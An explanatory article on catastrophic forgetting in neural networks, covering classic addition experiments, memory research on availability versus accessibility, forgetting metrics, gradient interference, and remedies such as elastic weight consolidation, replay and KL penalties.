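# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks: how it is measured, and how lost capabilities differ from suppressed ones

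## How later training harms earlier learning, and why a low score is ambiguous

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is the tendency of an artificial neural network to lose earlier learning when it trains on something new. Psychologists who used networks as models of human memory described it at the end of the 1980s, and it still affects large language models. The name suggests that the earlier learning is gone, though often no one has checked. A network that stops giving the right answers may have lost the information behind them, or it may still hold that information but no longer use it. An ordinary test gives the same low score in either case.

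### What training changes

It is probably safer to picture a neural network as a very long formula with adjustable numbers than as a model of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines neural networks as simplified models of the brain, made up of many units (the counterparts of neurons) and weights, which are numbers that measure the strength of the connections between units, but the brain comparison is a stretch for the networks now in use.

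An input enters the network as a list of numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by the weights on its connections, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed function $f$. What comes out is the unit's activation:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

Whatever a network has learned must be in its weights, because they change only during training, while its activations change with every input.

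Training needs a measure of error, the loss, which is large when the output is far from the right answer and small when it is close. A gradient step then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the fraction is the gradient, or the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Take a network with one weight, 0.5, that multiplies its input. Given 2, it outputs 1. If the right answer is 3 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 4 and the gradient is −8. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises to 0.9, the output becomes 1.8 and the loss drops to 1.44. Suppose this network had earlier learned to answer 0.5 when given 1. After the step, it answers 0.9. The rule uses only the loss on the current example,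 so it has no term that preserves the earlier answer.

Language models train by the same rule on a much larger scale. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of general text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further, usually on a smaller and narrower dataset. They fine-tune because retraining from scratch for every new skill would cost far too much. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained a model of 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics, one three-thousandth as much. The model got better at predicting mathematical text and worse at predicting the general text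 it had started from.

### The addition experiment

Researchers in the 1980s already knew that later learning in a network disturbs earlier learning. McCloskey and Cohen, whose 1989 chapter made the problem famous, complained that their colleagues described it as "mild and/or readily avoided". *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work, describes the experiment they used to show otherwise.

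McCloskey and Cohen first trained a network on an old task, the 17 "ones" addition facts (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9). Once it had learned these, they trained it on a new task, the 17 "twos" facts, and kept testing it on the ones. Within five passes of training on the twos, its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass the network got none of the ones right.

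*Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes the network, which had 28 input units, 50 hidden units (units between input and output) and 24 output units. Each digit in a sum had twelve input units and switched on three neighbouring ones. The digits 1 and 2 had two of these units in common, so the inputs for 1+5 and 2+5 were quite similar. Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network and repeated the experiment with 16 sums in each list, leaving out 1+2 and 2+1 because they belonged to both. They counted an answer as correct if the output was closer to the right number's pattern than to any other number's. After one pass through the twos, the average number of correct answers on the ones fell from 16 to 8.6, and by the fifth pass it was 2.8, or about 18%. This is close to the original result, which was therefore probably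 not a fluke of one run.

When McCloskey and Cohen mixed the addition problems together and drew them at random, the same kind of network learned them all, so the sums themselves were not too hard. The network forgot because it trained on one block and then another, with no return to the first. Hetherington and Seidenberg thought this schedule was too rigid to reveal much about how children learn arithmetic. They also found that the network relearned the ones sums faster than it learned comparable new sums, an effect known as savings, so some of the old learning must have survived.

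For psychologists the abruptness was the embarrassing part, since people do not forget like this. In a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned pairs such as "dax" and "regal", then learned new adjectives for the same nonsense syllables, and lost the first list only gradually. A network that McCloskey and Cohen put through a similar procedure lost it abruptly. (Animals may be another matter. French mentions rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds and then after 8, and whose switch back to 40 went no faster than the switch to 8 had gone.)

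Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found a similar problem in networks that studied items one after another and were then tested on recognising them. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Their ability to tell studied items from unstudied ones also did not improve steadily with learning, and sometimes got worse.

Catastrophic forgetting is less general than the word "catastrophic" suggests. *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* (2021) describes a network of a different design that was trained on the ones for 2,000 steps and then on the twos for another 2,000. Its loss on both sets fell in both phases, so learning each set helped with the other. This seems reasonable, since one rule of addition covers both sets, and a network that has found the rule has little to overwrite. The 1989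 collapse therefore depended on the kind of network and the training schedule, but similar collapses also occur in larger, modern networks. When Marek and colleagues trained a small modern language model (2 million weights) on addition, then on reversing digits, then on sorting them, then on addition modulo 1,000, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the later ones.

### Stability and plasticity

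French traces catastrophic forgetting to the shared weights that make networks useful. Because a network uses the same weights for every input, it can give sensible answers to inputs it has never seen, and it keeps working when an input is noisy or incomplete. For the same reason, changing the weights for one input also affects the network's answers to others. A lookup table stores each answer in its own slot, so adding an entry leaves the rest unchanged, but it can't answer questions outside the table.

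A learning system has to be plastic enough to take in new material and stable enough to keep what it already has. Steps that help with one tend to hurt the other, which researchers call the stability–plasticity problem. For example, a very small learning rate would protect the old task, but the network would hardly learn the new one.

Marek and colleagues argue that a network must lose old learning to gain new learning only under certain conditions. One is that it has no spare capacity. They trained a model of 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, mostly English, or some 17,000 tokens per weight, and it could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model pretrained on just 20 tokens per weight had spare capacity and could improve at Spanish while keeping its English. But spare capacity was not enough on its own. Both models also trained with a penalty for changing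 their predictions on text they had generated before the Spanish training began, which discouraged them from losing their English. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. A model with spare capacity may therefore do badly on its old task after fine-tuning simply because nothing in the training rewarded the old answers, and in that case it is far from clear that learning the new task required destroying the old learning.

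### Available and accessible

Researchers studying human memory encountered this ambiguity two decades before the addition experiment. Koriat (2000) gives an everyday example in which someone can't recall an acquaintance's name but later remembers it, or immediately recognizes it in a list, so the name was in memory all along. Showing that this happens on a large scale, and measuring it, takes some care.

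Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, tested 929 high-school pupils around Toronto. The pupils heard a recorded list of 12, 24 or 48 words once. Each word or small group of words followed the name of its category, as in "weapons—bomb, cannon", and the pupils were told to remember the words and not to bother with the categories. For the test, half of each class got a booklet with the category names printed in it, and the other half got numbered blank lines.

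The pupils given the category names recalled more words on all nine lists, though on one short list the difference was too small to count. The difference was largest for the list of 48 words from 48 different categories, where the cued pupils recalled about 35 words and the others about 16, a difference of 19.8 words, or 126%. Both groups had heard the same tape under the same conditions, and nobody knew beforehand which booklet they would get. The two groups must therefore have stored the same number of words on average, so the uncued pupils must also have stored the extra 20 words. When they took a second test with the category names, they recalled more, though not quite as many as the group that had the names from the start.

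Guessing could explain the cued pupils' higher scores, since someone who reads "weapons" might write "bomb" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this on the list with the smallest reliable gap between cued and uncued recall, where guessing would matter most. The cued pupils wrote 3.1 more words each than the uncued ones. Based on how often people name the listed words when given the category, guessing would add only about 0.16 of a correct word, while the cued pupils' actual advantage was 1.7 correct words.

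They called information available if it is in the memory store, and accessible if a person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. Information can be available without being accessible, so a failure to recall something is poor evidence that it is gone. They also acknowledged that some of the words might really have decayed or been erased by later words on the list. They used category names as cues instead of asking the pupils which words they recognised, because a recognition test would have shown them the answers. With only a category name, the pupils had to recall the words themselves. Any attempt to bring back what a network seems to have lost raises the same worry, that the attempt itself supplies the answer.

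Networks can show the same gap. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people only. With some kinds of new facts, recall of one old set collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and then began to decline slowly. The old biographies never reappeared in training, so the model cannot have relearned them. Someone who tested the model only at the low point would have concluded that it had lost those facts.

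### Two networks that score 10%

Two hypothetical networks learn to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal and get nearly all of them right. Both then train on vehicles, and their accuracy on the animals falls to 10%, the level expected from random guessing.

In the first network, the new training has overwritten the weights it used to distinguish foxes from badgers. Its activations for the two photographs are no more useful for telling the animals apart than those of a network never trained on animals, and retraining it on the animals takes as long as training that network would. This is roughly what erasure means, though a proper definition has to specify the comparison with a network that never learned the task. The second network still produces clearly different activations for foxes and badgers, but its last layer now classifies nearly everything as some sort of vehicle. Its capability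 is suppressed, meaning that it is still stored in the weights but does not show in normal use.

The second network's ability to recognize animals is easier to restore. A small correction to the last layer might be enough, or a short round of training on a handful of old photographs. The first network needs most of the original training time and the full collection of photographs, which may no longer exist. An engineer who confuses the two will either run a long retraining that was never necessary or spend a week looking for a quick fix to a network that has nothing left to recover.

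Suppose instead that someone wanted to remove what the same two networks had learned about animals, perhaps because the photographs were private and their owner wants them out. In a language model, the material might be instructions for making a weapon. Both networks meet this person's target of 10%, but only the first has lost what it learned. The second would pass the same test with the material still in its weights, and if the developer publishes those weights, anyone who downloads them can try the engineer's quick repair.

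## Forgetting measured by performance

Test accuracy does not separate the two animal networks, but nearly every study of forgetting starts with it because it is easy to measure and requires no access to the weights. The amount of forgetting a study reports depends a good deal on which scores the researchers compare, how often they run the test, and which answers they count as correct.

### The accuracy matrix

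Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing a network on every task each time it finishes learning one. The scores form a matrix whose entry $A(i,j)$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training stage $i$, on test examples that the network never trained on. For a network that learns three tasks in turn, it might look like this (the dashes stand for tasks still to come):

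| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 0.95 | – | – |
| After stage 2 | 0.97 | 0.92 | – |
| After stage 3 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The simplest summary is the final average accuracy, which is the mean of the last row. With $T$ tasks,

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} A(T,j)$$

and here it is (0.40 + 0.70 + 0.90)/3, or 0.667. A low value can come from forgetting, but also from never having learned the tasks properly.

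Backward transfer compares the final accuracy on each old task with the accuracy right after the network learned it:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\bigl(A(T,j) - A(j,j)\bigr)$$

Backward transfer leaves out the last task because no task came after it. In the example, accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.40 on task 1 and from 0.92 to 0.70 on task 2, so backward transfer is (−0.55 − 0.22)/2, or −0.385. A negative value means forgetting, while a positive one means that later tasks helped with earlier ones.

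Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, start from the best score the network ever had on the task before the final stage:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Bigl(\max_{i<T} A(i,j) - A(T,j)\Bigr)$$

This average forgetting is (0.57 + 0.22)/2, or 0.395. It has the opposite sign to backward transfer and is 0.01 larger in magnitude, because the network got better at task 1 while learning task 2. Average forgetting measures the fall on task 1 from 0.97, while backward transfer measures it from 0.95, and the extra 0.02 is averaged over two old tasks. The two measures have the same magnitude if no task improves after its own stage.

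The gap can be larger. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on a task runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 over four stages, which makes the forgetting 0.3 by their measure and 0.2 by the older one. They prefer the maximum because it accounts for what the network gained along the way. However, the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high, so their measure will show some forgetting even where accuracy only fluctuates.

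Papers also use the same name for different formulas, so anyone comparing forgetting across papers has to check the formula first. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) credit the "average forgetting" in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* to Chaudhry and colleagues, but their formula subtracts the later score from the score right after learning, which would give 0.385 here.

A network that learned little also scores better on both measures, because it has little to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on 20 tasks, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's data, the final average accuracy was 0.53 and backward transfer was −0.08. With five passes, they were 0.43 and −0.40. These figures imply that the network's average accuracy on a task it had just learned was about 0.61 with one pass and about 0.81 with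 five, so it had more accuracy to lose after five passes. A network that learns nothing has a backward transfer of zero, which is why Chaudhry and colleagues pair their measure with one they call intransigence. This is the gap between the network's accuracy on its newest task and that of a reference model with access to all the data at once.

The entries in the matrix also depend on whether the tester specifies which task an input comes from. Suppose a network learns the ten digits in five pairs, starting with 0 and 1 and ending with 8 and 9. If the tester specifies which pair an image comes from, the network only has to choose between two digits. Otherwise it has to choose among ten. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that the harder version is more realistic, since in practice nobody supplies the hint. The easier version can help distinguish suppression from erasure. For example, the animal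 network that classified everything as a vehicle would probably do much better if the tester ruled vehicles out.

### Answers that flip

A model's average score can stay the same even as the questions it answers correctly change. If a model forgets one American president and learns another, its score on a history test is the same, but someone who asks about the first president is worse off. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) therefore track each question separately in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They define forgetting as the share of questions that a model answered correctly before a round of training and incorrectly after it. They call the share that went from wrong to right backward transfer, although Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use that term for the net change.

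They applied this to nearly 30 pairs of language models, each pair being a model before and after further training, on about 100 sets of questions, and ran every test at least three times. Most of the questions were multiple choice, so some of the flips were luck. A model that guesses evenly among $k$ options gets one lucky answer for every $k-1$ wrong ones. If its accuracy is $a$, lucky answers make up $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the total. Harmon and colleagues multiply this by the error rate after training to estimate how many answers would flip from right to wrong by chance:

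$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,\bigl(1-a_{\text{after}}\bigr)$$

They subtract the result from the observed share of answers that flipped from right to wrong. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of answers flip from right to wrong. Lucky answers made up 6.7% of the total before training. Multiplying that by the 30% error rate after training gives 2%, which leaves 8% as forgetting. The paper gives "about 6%", which does not follow from its formula. They also calculate the maximum possible forgetting, which excludes lucky answers because the model had no knowledge behind them to lose. For this test it is 80% minus 6.7%, or 73.3%.

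The tables in an earlier version (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) show how much forgetting an average can hide. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model lost 8.2% of its answers and gained 11.0%. Its overall accuracy would show only an improvement of about three points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, gained 35.0% on mathematics and lost 29.0% in a category labelled "culture", which consists of one test about sports and one about film recommendations.

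Small amounts of measured forgetting may not be real, because the correction for guessing is probably too weak. It assumes that a question the model got right by luck before training is no more likely than any other to be answered wrong afterwards. But the model often still has to guess at that question after training. A model that knows the same 60% of a four-option test before and after training, and guesses the rest, scores about 70% each time. By luck alone, about 7.5% of its answers change from right to wrong (0.4 × ¼ × ¾), but the correction allows for only 3%, so the model appears to have forgotten 4.5% of the test when it has forgotten nothing.

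Real models probably repeat many of their guesses, which would make the error smaller. INTELLECT-2 shows 1.3% forgetting, even though Harmon and colleagues suspect that training barely changed the model, so a figure of 2% or 3% may still be mostly noise. OpenMath2, a model with 8 billion weights trained on mathematics, shows 28.8% forgetting out of a possible 54.5%. Luck can't explain a figure that large, though something other than lost knowledge might.

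### Drops between tests

The accuracy matrix has one row per training stage, so it doesn't show changes within a stage. De Lange and colleagues instead tested networks after every weight update and found that accuracy on old tasks often drops sharply as soon as a new task begins, then partly recovers before the stage ends. They named this dip the stability gap.

De Lange and colleagues found this dip in accuracy even in methods designed to prevent forgetting. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 classes of photograph, five at a time, with replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training on new ones. Its final average accuracy was 32.9%. They also recorded the lowest accuracy the network reached on each old task after learning it. These minimums averaged 0.5%, no better than guessing. When they tested only every 1,000 updates, the average was 3.6%, so even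 fairly frequent testing missed the bottom of the dip.

The dip grows when successive tasks have less in common. With three tasks of rotated digits, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final average accuracy by 6.6 percentage points and average minimum accuracy from 94.3% to 69.2%.

De Lange and colleagues offer an explanation. At the start of a new task, the network already fits the stored examples, so their loss has almost no gradient and the new task drives nearly all of the first updates. Once accuracy on the old examples falls, their gradient grows and the network relearns them. If this is right, a recovery under replay is weak evidence that the old learning survived the dip, because the network kept training on old examples. The language model that partly recovered its invented biographies is better evidence, because it never saw them again. De Lange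 and colleagues also saw dips and recoveries with methods that store no old examples and instead penalise changes to the network's outputs or to its important weights. A network at the bottom of such a dip would fail the test, then pass it a few hundred updates later without seeing any of the old material again.

### Loss instead of accuracy

Accuracy falls only when an answer changes from right to wrong. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability a model gives the right answer from 0.9 to 0.4, with the rest spread thinly over other answers. The model still picks the right answer, so its accuracy is unchanged, but its loss on that question rises from 0.11 to 0.92. If the probability then falls to 0.35, another answer might overtake it. The model would get the question wrong, though its loss would rise by only another 0.13. A fall in accuracy can therefore look sudden even when the underlying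 probabilities changed gradually.

Loss also suits language models because it can be measured without test questions. Researchers can take ordinary text of the kind the model first trained on and measure how well the model predicts each next token before and after fine-tuning. The model doesn't generate any text, so researchers don't have to extract answers or handle refusals.

A rise in loss of, say, 0.05 means little to most people, so Marek and colleagues convert it into an equivalent cut in pretraining data. Because a model's loss on general text falls as it pretrains on more of that text, they can work out how much pretraining would have produced the loss it has after fine-tuning. A value of 90% means that the model now predicts general text as well as if it had pretrained on 10% fewer tokens. For a model pretrained on 30 billion tokens, fine-tuning would have undone the benefit of the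 last 3 billion.

Equating a rise in loss with a reduction in pretraining text is a good way to express how severe forgetting is, but it describes poorly what the model forgot. Pretraining on a tenth less text would presumably leave a model slightly worse at almost everything. Fine-tuning could produce the same average loss by making the model much worse at one subject and no worse at the others. It could also raise the loss by changing the style of text the model expects, while leaving its factual knowledge mostly intact.

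### Wrong for other reasons

OpenMath2 was trained on mathematics, yet on mathematics questions it lost 17.1% out of a possible 30.5% and gained only 6.9%. It seems more likely that the model picked up habits that did not suit the test than that so much training on mathematics destroyed its mathematical ability.

Answer format is the most obvious of these habits. Harmon and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to finish with a line such as "Answer: B", and used a program to find the letter. A model that gives the right answer in another form scores zero. When they read individual responses, they found that some models trained on code put the answer inside a Python program, and others replied with a number when the options were numbers, although the test required a letter. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct sometimes produced random text in several languages.

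They tested the same coding models in two ways, which shows how much this matters. With a plain chat prompt, the models appeared to have forgotten a great deal. They appeared to have forgotten much less when the prompt included a few worked examples to demonstrate the format. The weights were identical in both tests, so the difference can't be due to training having destroyed knowledge. Worked examples don't suit every test, however. On a test of truthfulness or safety, they would steer the behaviour that the test is meant to measure. The 2026 version of the study also uses a second language model to pick out answers, which helps when the right answer appears in an unexpected form.

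Refusals cause a similar problem. A model that declines a question gets the same mark as one that doesn't know the answer, so a model that now refuses more often may appear to have lost knowledge. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for changes in fine-tuned models, measures willingness to answer separately. It counts refusals on harmless school mathematics, dangerous requests, and questions that leave out necessary information.

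Output length can affect measured performance because testers cap it. Harmon and colleagues allowed most models 32,768 tokens per answer, but allowed two mathematics models only 4,096. A model that reasons for longer after training may reach the cap before it answers. Models also failed to answer when Harmon and colleagues averaged the weights of a reasoning model with those of the model it came from. The resulting model often repeated words or phrases and gave no final answer.

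Prompt wording is harder to control, because every test has to use some wording. Fine-tuning on legal documents might leave a model able to answer a question in one phrasing but not in another. To check for this, Thede and colleagues reword questions from standard tests and also vary the language. After they trained an 80-billion-weight Qwen model on legal data, its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and by 0.7% on following instructions, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. Someone who ran only the two standard tests would have seen no sign of forgetting.

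Thede and colleagues sort their tests by what a model can do when prompted ideally, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. They count any harmful change as forgetting, which is much broader than counting only a fall in performance on the old task. Sorting the tests is useful because a model that has started to write longer answers has probably not lost any knowledge. But nobody knows the ideal prompt for a given model, and fine-tuning may well change it, so a lower score on the tests of what a model can do might still mean that the testers used the wrong prompt.

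### What a score leaves open

Removing these confounds makes a score more accurate but doesn't establish whether the model has lost the knowledge or only failed to show it on the test. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their corrected figure may count as forgotten some knowledge that the model still has. There are signs that this happens often. For example, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) found in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* that linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's frozen activations, can retain much of the accuracy that the network's own output has lost on old tasks.

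Restoring the score does not settle whether an ability was lost or suppressed. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached a small side network, about 0.13% of the size of the main model, to fine-tuned models whose general abilities had declined. With the fine-tuned weights frozen, the average general score rose to 93.4% of the original models' average. This suggests that much of the ability was still in those weights. But the repair method had been trained on general questions with their answers, so some of the improvement may have come from the repair.

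A score above chance on an earlier task does not prove that the network retained anything it learned from that task. In the worked example, the network still got 40% on task 1 at the end. Because tasks often overlap, a network trained only on tasks 2 and 3 might also get 40% on task 1, in which case the original network may have retained nothing specific to task 1. The accuracy matrix does not include this comparison, so it would require training a second network.

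## Interference and why learning new material changes old answers

Interference occurs when training on new material changes a network's old answers because both depend on the same weights. A single gradient step is enough to show how this happens, and that it can happen in a network with plenty of unused capacity.

### One step for the new task

Write $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ for the losses on the two tasks, and $\nabla L$ for the list of a loss's gradients, one for each weight. A step for the new task changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L_{\text{new}}$. If the step is small, the old loss changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in each weight, added up over all the weights:

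$$L_{\text{old}}(w-\eta\nabla L_{\text{new}})-L_{\text{old}}(w)\;\approx\;-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

The dot is the inner product, which is the sum of the weight-by-weight products of the two gradients. If the sum is positive, the step also lowers the old loss. If it is negative, the step raises the old loss, and if it is zero, the old loss is roughly unchanged. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) call the positive case transfer and the negative case interference in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*.

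A measurement over a whole network can hide conflicts within its parts. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) compared the gradients of different subjects, such as mathematics and question answering, while a language model trained on them together. Over the full model, the gradients were nearly at right angles, so their inner product was close to zero, but within individual modules they consistently conflicted or consistently agreed.

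A model with two weights shows how training on a new input can make an old answer worse. Its output is $w\cdot x$, its weights start at (1, 0), and its loss is half the squared error. The old input is (1, 0) with target 1, and the model's output is correct. The new input is (0.6, 0.8) with target 0, but the output is 0.6. The gradient for the new input is the error times the input, or (0.36, 0.48), so one gradient descent step with learning rate 1 moves the weights to (0.64, −0.48). The output for the new input is now 0, but the output for the old input has dropped from 1 to 0.64.

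The inner product formula predicts no harm here, because a loss at its minimum has a gradient of zero. It holds only for small steps, though. Halfway through this step the old answer is 0.82, the old gradient is (−0.18, 0), the new one is (0.18, 0.24), and their inner product is about −0.03. A network that has learned its old task well always starts from this position, so the harm comes from the next term in the approximation, which grows with the square of the weight change. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, shows that for a linear model like this one, that term is the whole of the forgetting:

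$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[(\Delta\cdot x)^2\bigr]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the total change in the weights, and the average is over old inputs. For the example, the formula gives ½ × 0.36², or about 0.065.

The old answer changed because the two inputs overlap. *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks* (2026) states that correcting one answer changes every other answer by that correction times the overlap between the inputs. Here the correction was −0.6 and the overlap is 0.6, so the old answer changed by −0.36. In the addition experiment, learning the twos disturbed the ones because sums such as 1+5 and 2+5 had similar inputs but needed different answers.

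The network had enough capacity to fit both inputs, since the weights (1, −0.75) give 1 for the old input and 0 for the new one. Gradient descent did not reach these weights because it moves the weights along the new input, which is the shortest way to fit it (a distance of 0.6, compared with 0.75 to the solution that fits both). Störk's condition for learning without any forgetting is that some solution to the new task differs from the present weights only in directions that the old inputs do not use. The change from (1, 0) to (1, −0.75) meets this condition. If the new input had been (2, 0) with target 0, no weights would have fitted both inputs, and some loss would have been unavoidable.

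Is the old learning erased or suppressed in this example? Nothing in the two weights records that the first one used to be 1, so part of it is gone. But a model that started from (0, 0) and trained only on the new input would answer 0 to the old one, so the remaining 0.64 is left over from the old training. Interference therefore seems to predict partial erasure, to a degree that depends on how much the inputs overlap. A deep network complicates this, since the damage may fall on a few layers and leave the rest usable. (If all the old inputs overlap equally with the new one, their answers all shift together, which a single correction could reverse.)

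Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained networks on four tasks in turn, in robot control, image recognition and text, to find where interference occurs in the weights. They identified the directions in each weight matrix that stood out from what a random matrix would contain. Later training disproportionately changed the weights along the strongest of these directions, which earlier tasks had helped to form. When the researchers undid the part of a later task's weight changes that involved the outlying directions, the loss on earlier tasks fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. This locates the interference, but it is poor evidence that the old learning survived, because undoing a change restores values from an earlier copy of the network. Better evidence is that the strongest directions largely persisted from one task to the next, even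 as the loss on earlier tasks rose. In the layers examined closely, their overlap was 0.77 to 0.89, compared with at most 0.20 expected by chance.

### Elastic weight consolidation

In 2017 Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation, which tries to steer training towards solutions like (1, −0.75). It adds a penalty to the new loss, in the form that *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning* gives:

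$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{i})^2$$

Here $\theta$ are the weights, $\theta^*$ are their values after the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the Fisher information, an estimate of how sensitive the old outputs are to weight $i$. In the two-weight example, $F$ is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, so the penalty holds the first weight in place and leaves the second free. For any positive $\lambda$, the minimum is at (1, −0.75).

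The example makes the method look better than it is, because the old input used only one weight. If that input had been (0.6, 0.8), the changes that preserve its answer would have altered both weights together, and a penalty with one importance value per weight would have resisted those changes too. *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning* also reports that performance on old tasks became hard to maintain as the number of tasks grew.

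The formula for the two-weight model suggests another remedy, which is to train towards a minimum where the old loss is flat. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) argues that the same weight change does less harm there. In *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) used a training method that favours flat regions. After a second round of fine-tuning, a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model averaged 52.2% on general tests with this method and 45.2% without it. Some of the difference may come from less training, because the runs with this method went through the data once and the ordinary runs twice, to equalise the computation.

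### When the room runs out

A network can also run out of capacity, which is probably why the 6-million-weight model had to give up English to learn Spanish. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so that model could hold at most 3 megabytes of what it learned in pretraining. Its training on 17,000 tokens per weight is within the range used in practice, since developers train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run.

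They pretrained models of this size for different lengths of time, then fine-tuned each on Spanish until it reached the same target loss. They also varied the penalty on each model for changing its predictions on English. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target and forgot severely. A strong penalty reduced the forgetting, but the models that had pretrained longest could not reach the target in 100 passes through the data. When models of different sizes started from the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less.

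Limited capacity is the cause that most clearly predicts erasure. If a model has no room for both languages, learning the new one must erase some of what it had learned about English. However, Marek and colleagues inferred from model size and training length that their models were full, and did not measure what the weights stored.

The results of Li and colleagues seem to point the other way. After the same fine-tuning, the average general score rose by 0.2 points for a Llama-style model with 1.1 billion weights, fell by 6.7 for one with 7 billion, and fell by 9.3 for one with 13 billion. The smallest model had little to lose, since it started at 23% on a four-option knowledge test, no better than guessing. That doesn't explain why the 13-billion-weight model ended up below the 7-billion-weight one on the same test. Unlike Li and colleagues, Marek and colleagues matched their models on starting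 loss and on how much the models learned, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but size alone clearly doesn't protect a model from forgetting.

### Replay and the learning rate

Replay, in its simplest form, alternates training between old and new material, which lets a network use its spare capacity. Suppose the two-weight model alternates between its inputs. A step on the old input brings that answer back to 1 and leaves the weights at (1, −0.48). The next step on the new input lowers the old answer only to 0.87. After another step on the old input restores it to 1, the next step on the new input lowers it only to 0.95. The weights converge on (1, −0.75), the solution that a single step did not reach.

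Replay normally needs old data, which developers may not have. Marek and colleagues had the model write its own, starting from nothing but a marker that opens a text. Their penalty on changed predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's predictions and the fine-tuned model's on this text:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{before}}\,\|\,p_{\text{after}})=\sum_y p_{\text{before}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(y)}{p_{\text{after}}(y)}$$

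The sum runs over possible next tokens $y$ and is zero when the two sets of predictions agree. In the small model that learned addition and three other digit tasks in turn, training on self-generated examples of the earlier tasks eliminated the forgetting. With the KL penalty, a Llama model with about a billion weights learned Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and forgot almost nothing.

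The KL penalty should work because it comes close to penalising forgetting itself. Störk shows that for a fully trained model with the usual loss, forgetting equals the KL divergence between old and new predictions on the old data. Ordinary training on replayed text is less reliable. When Marek and colleagues replayed text from another developer's pretraining collection using the usual next-token loss, the Llama model forgot more than it did without replay, perhaps because that text was itself new to the model. The KL penalty worked on the same text.

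Replay can also protect abilities that the replayed examples do not cover. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to judge the stance of Chinese texts, which lowered its accuracy on four unrelated tests by an average of 4.3 points. With self-generated replay of four other kinds of task, accuracy on those tests rose by 1.1 points, and the model learned the new task just as well. When the number of training examples is fixed, however, replay leaves room for fewer new ones. In a medical test, Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 new examples with replayed ones. This reduced the largest loss on an old test from 1.6 points to 0.7, but it also reduced the gain on the new task from 1.2 points to 0.5.

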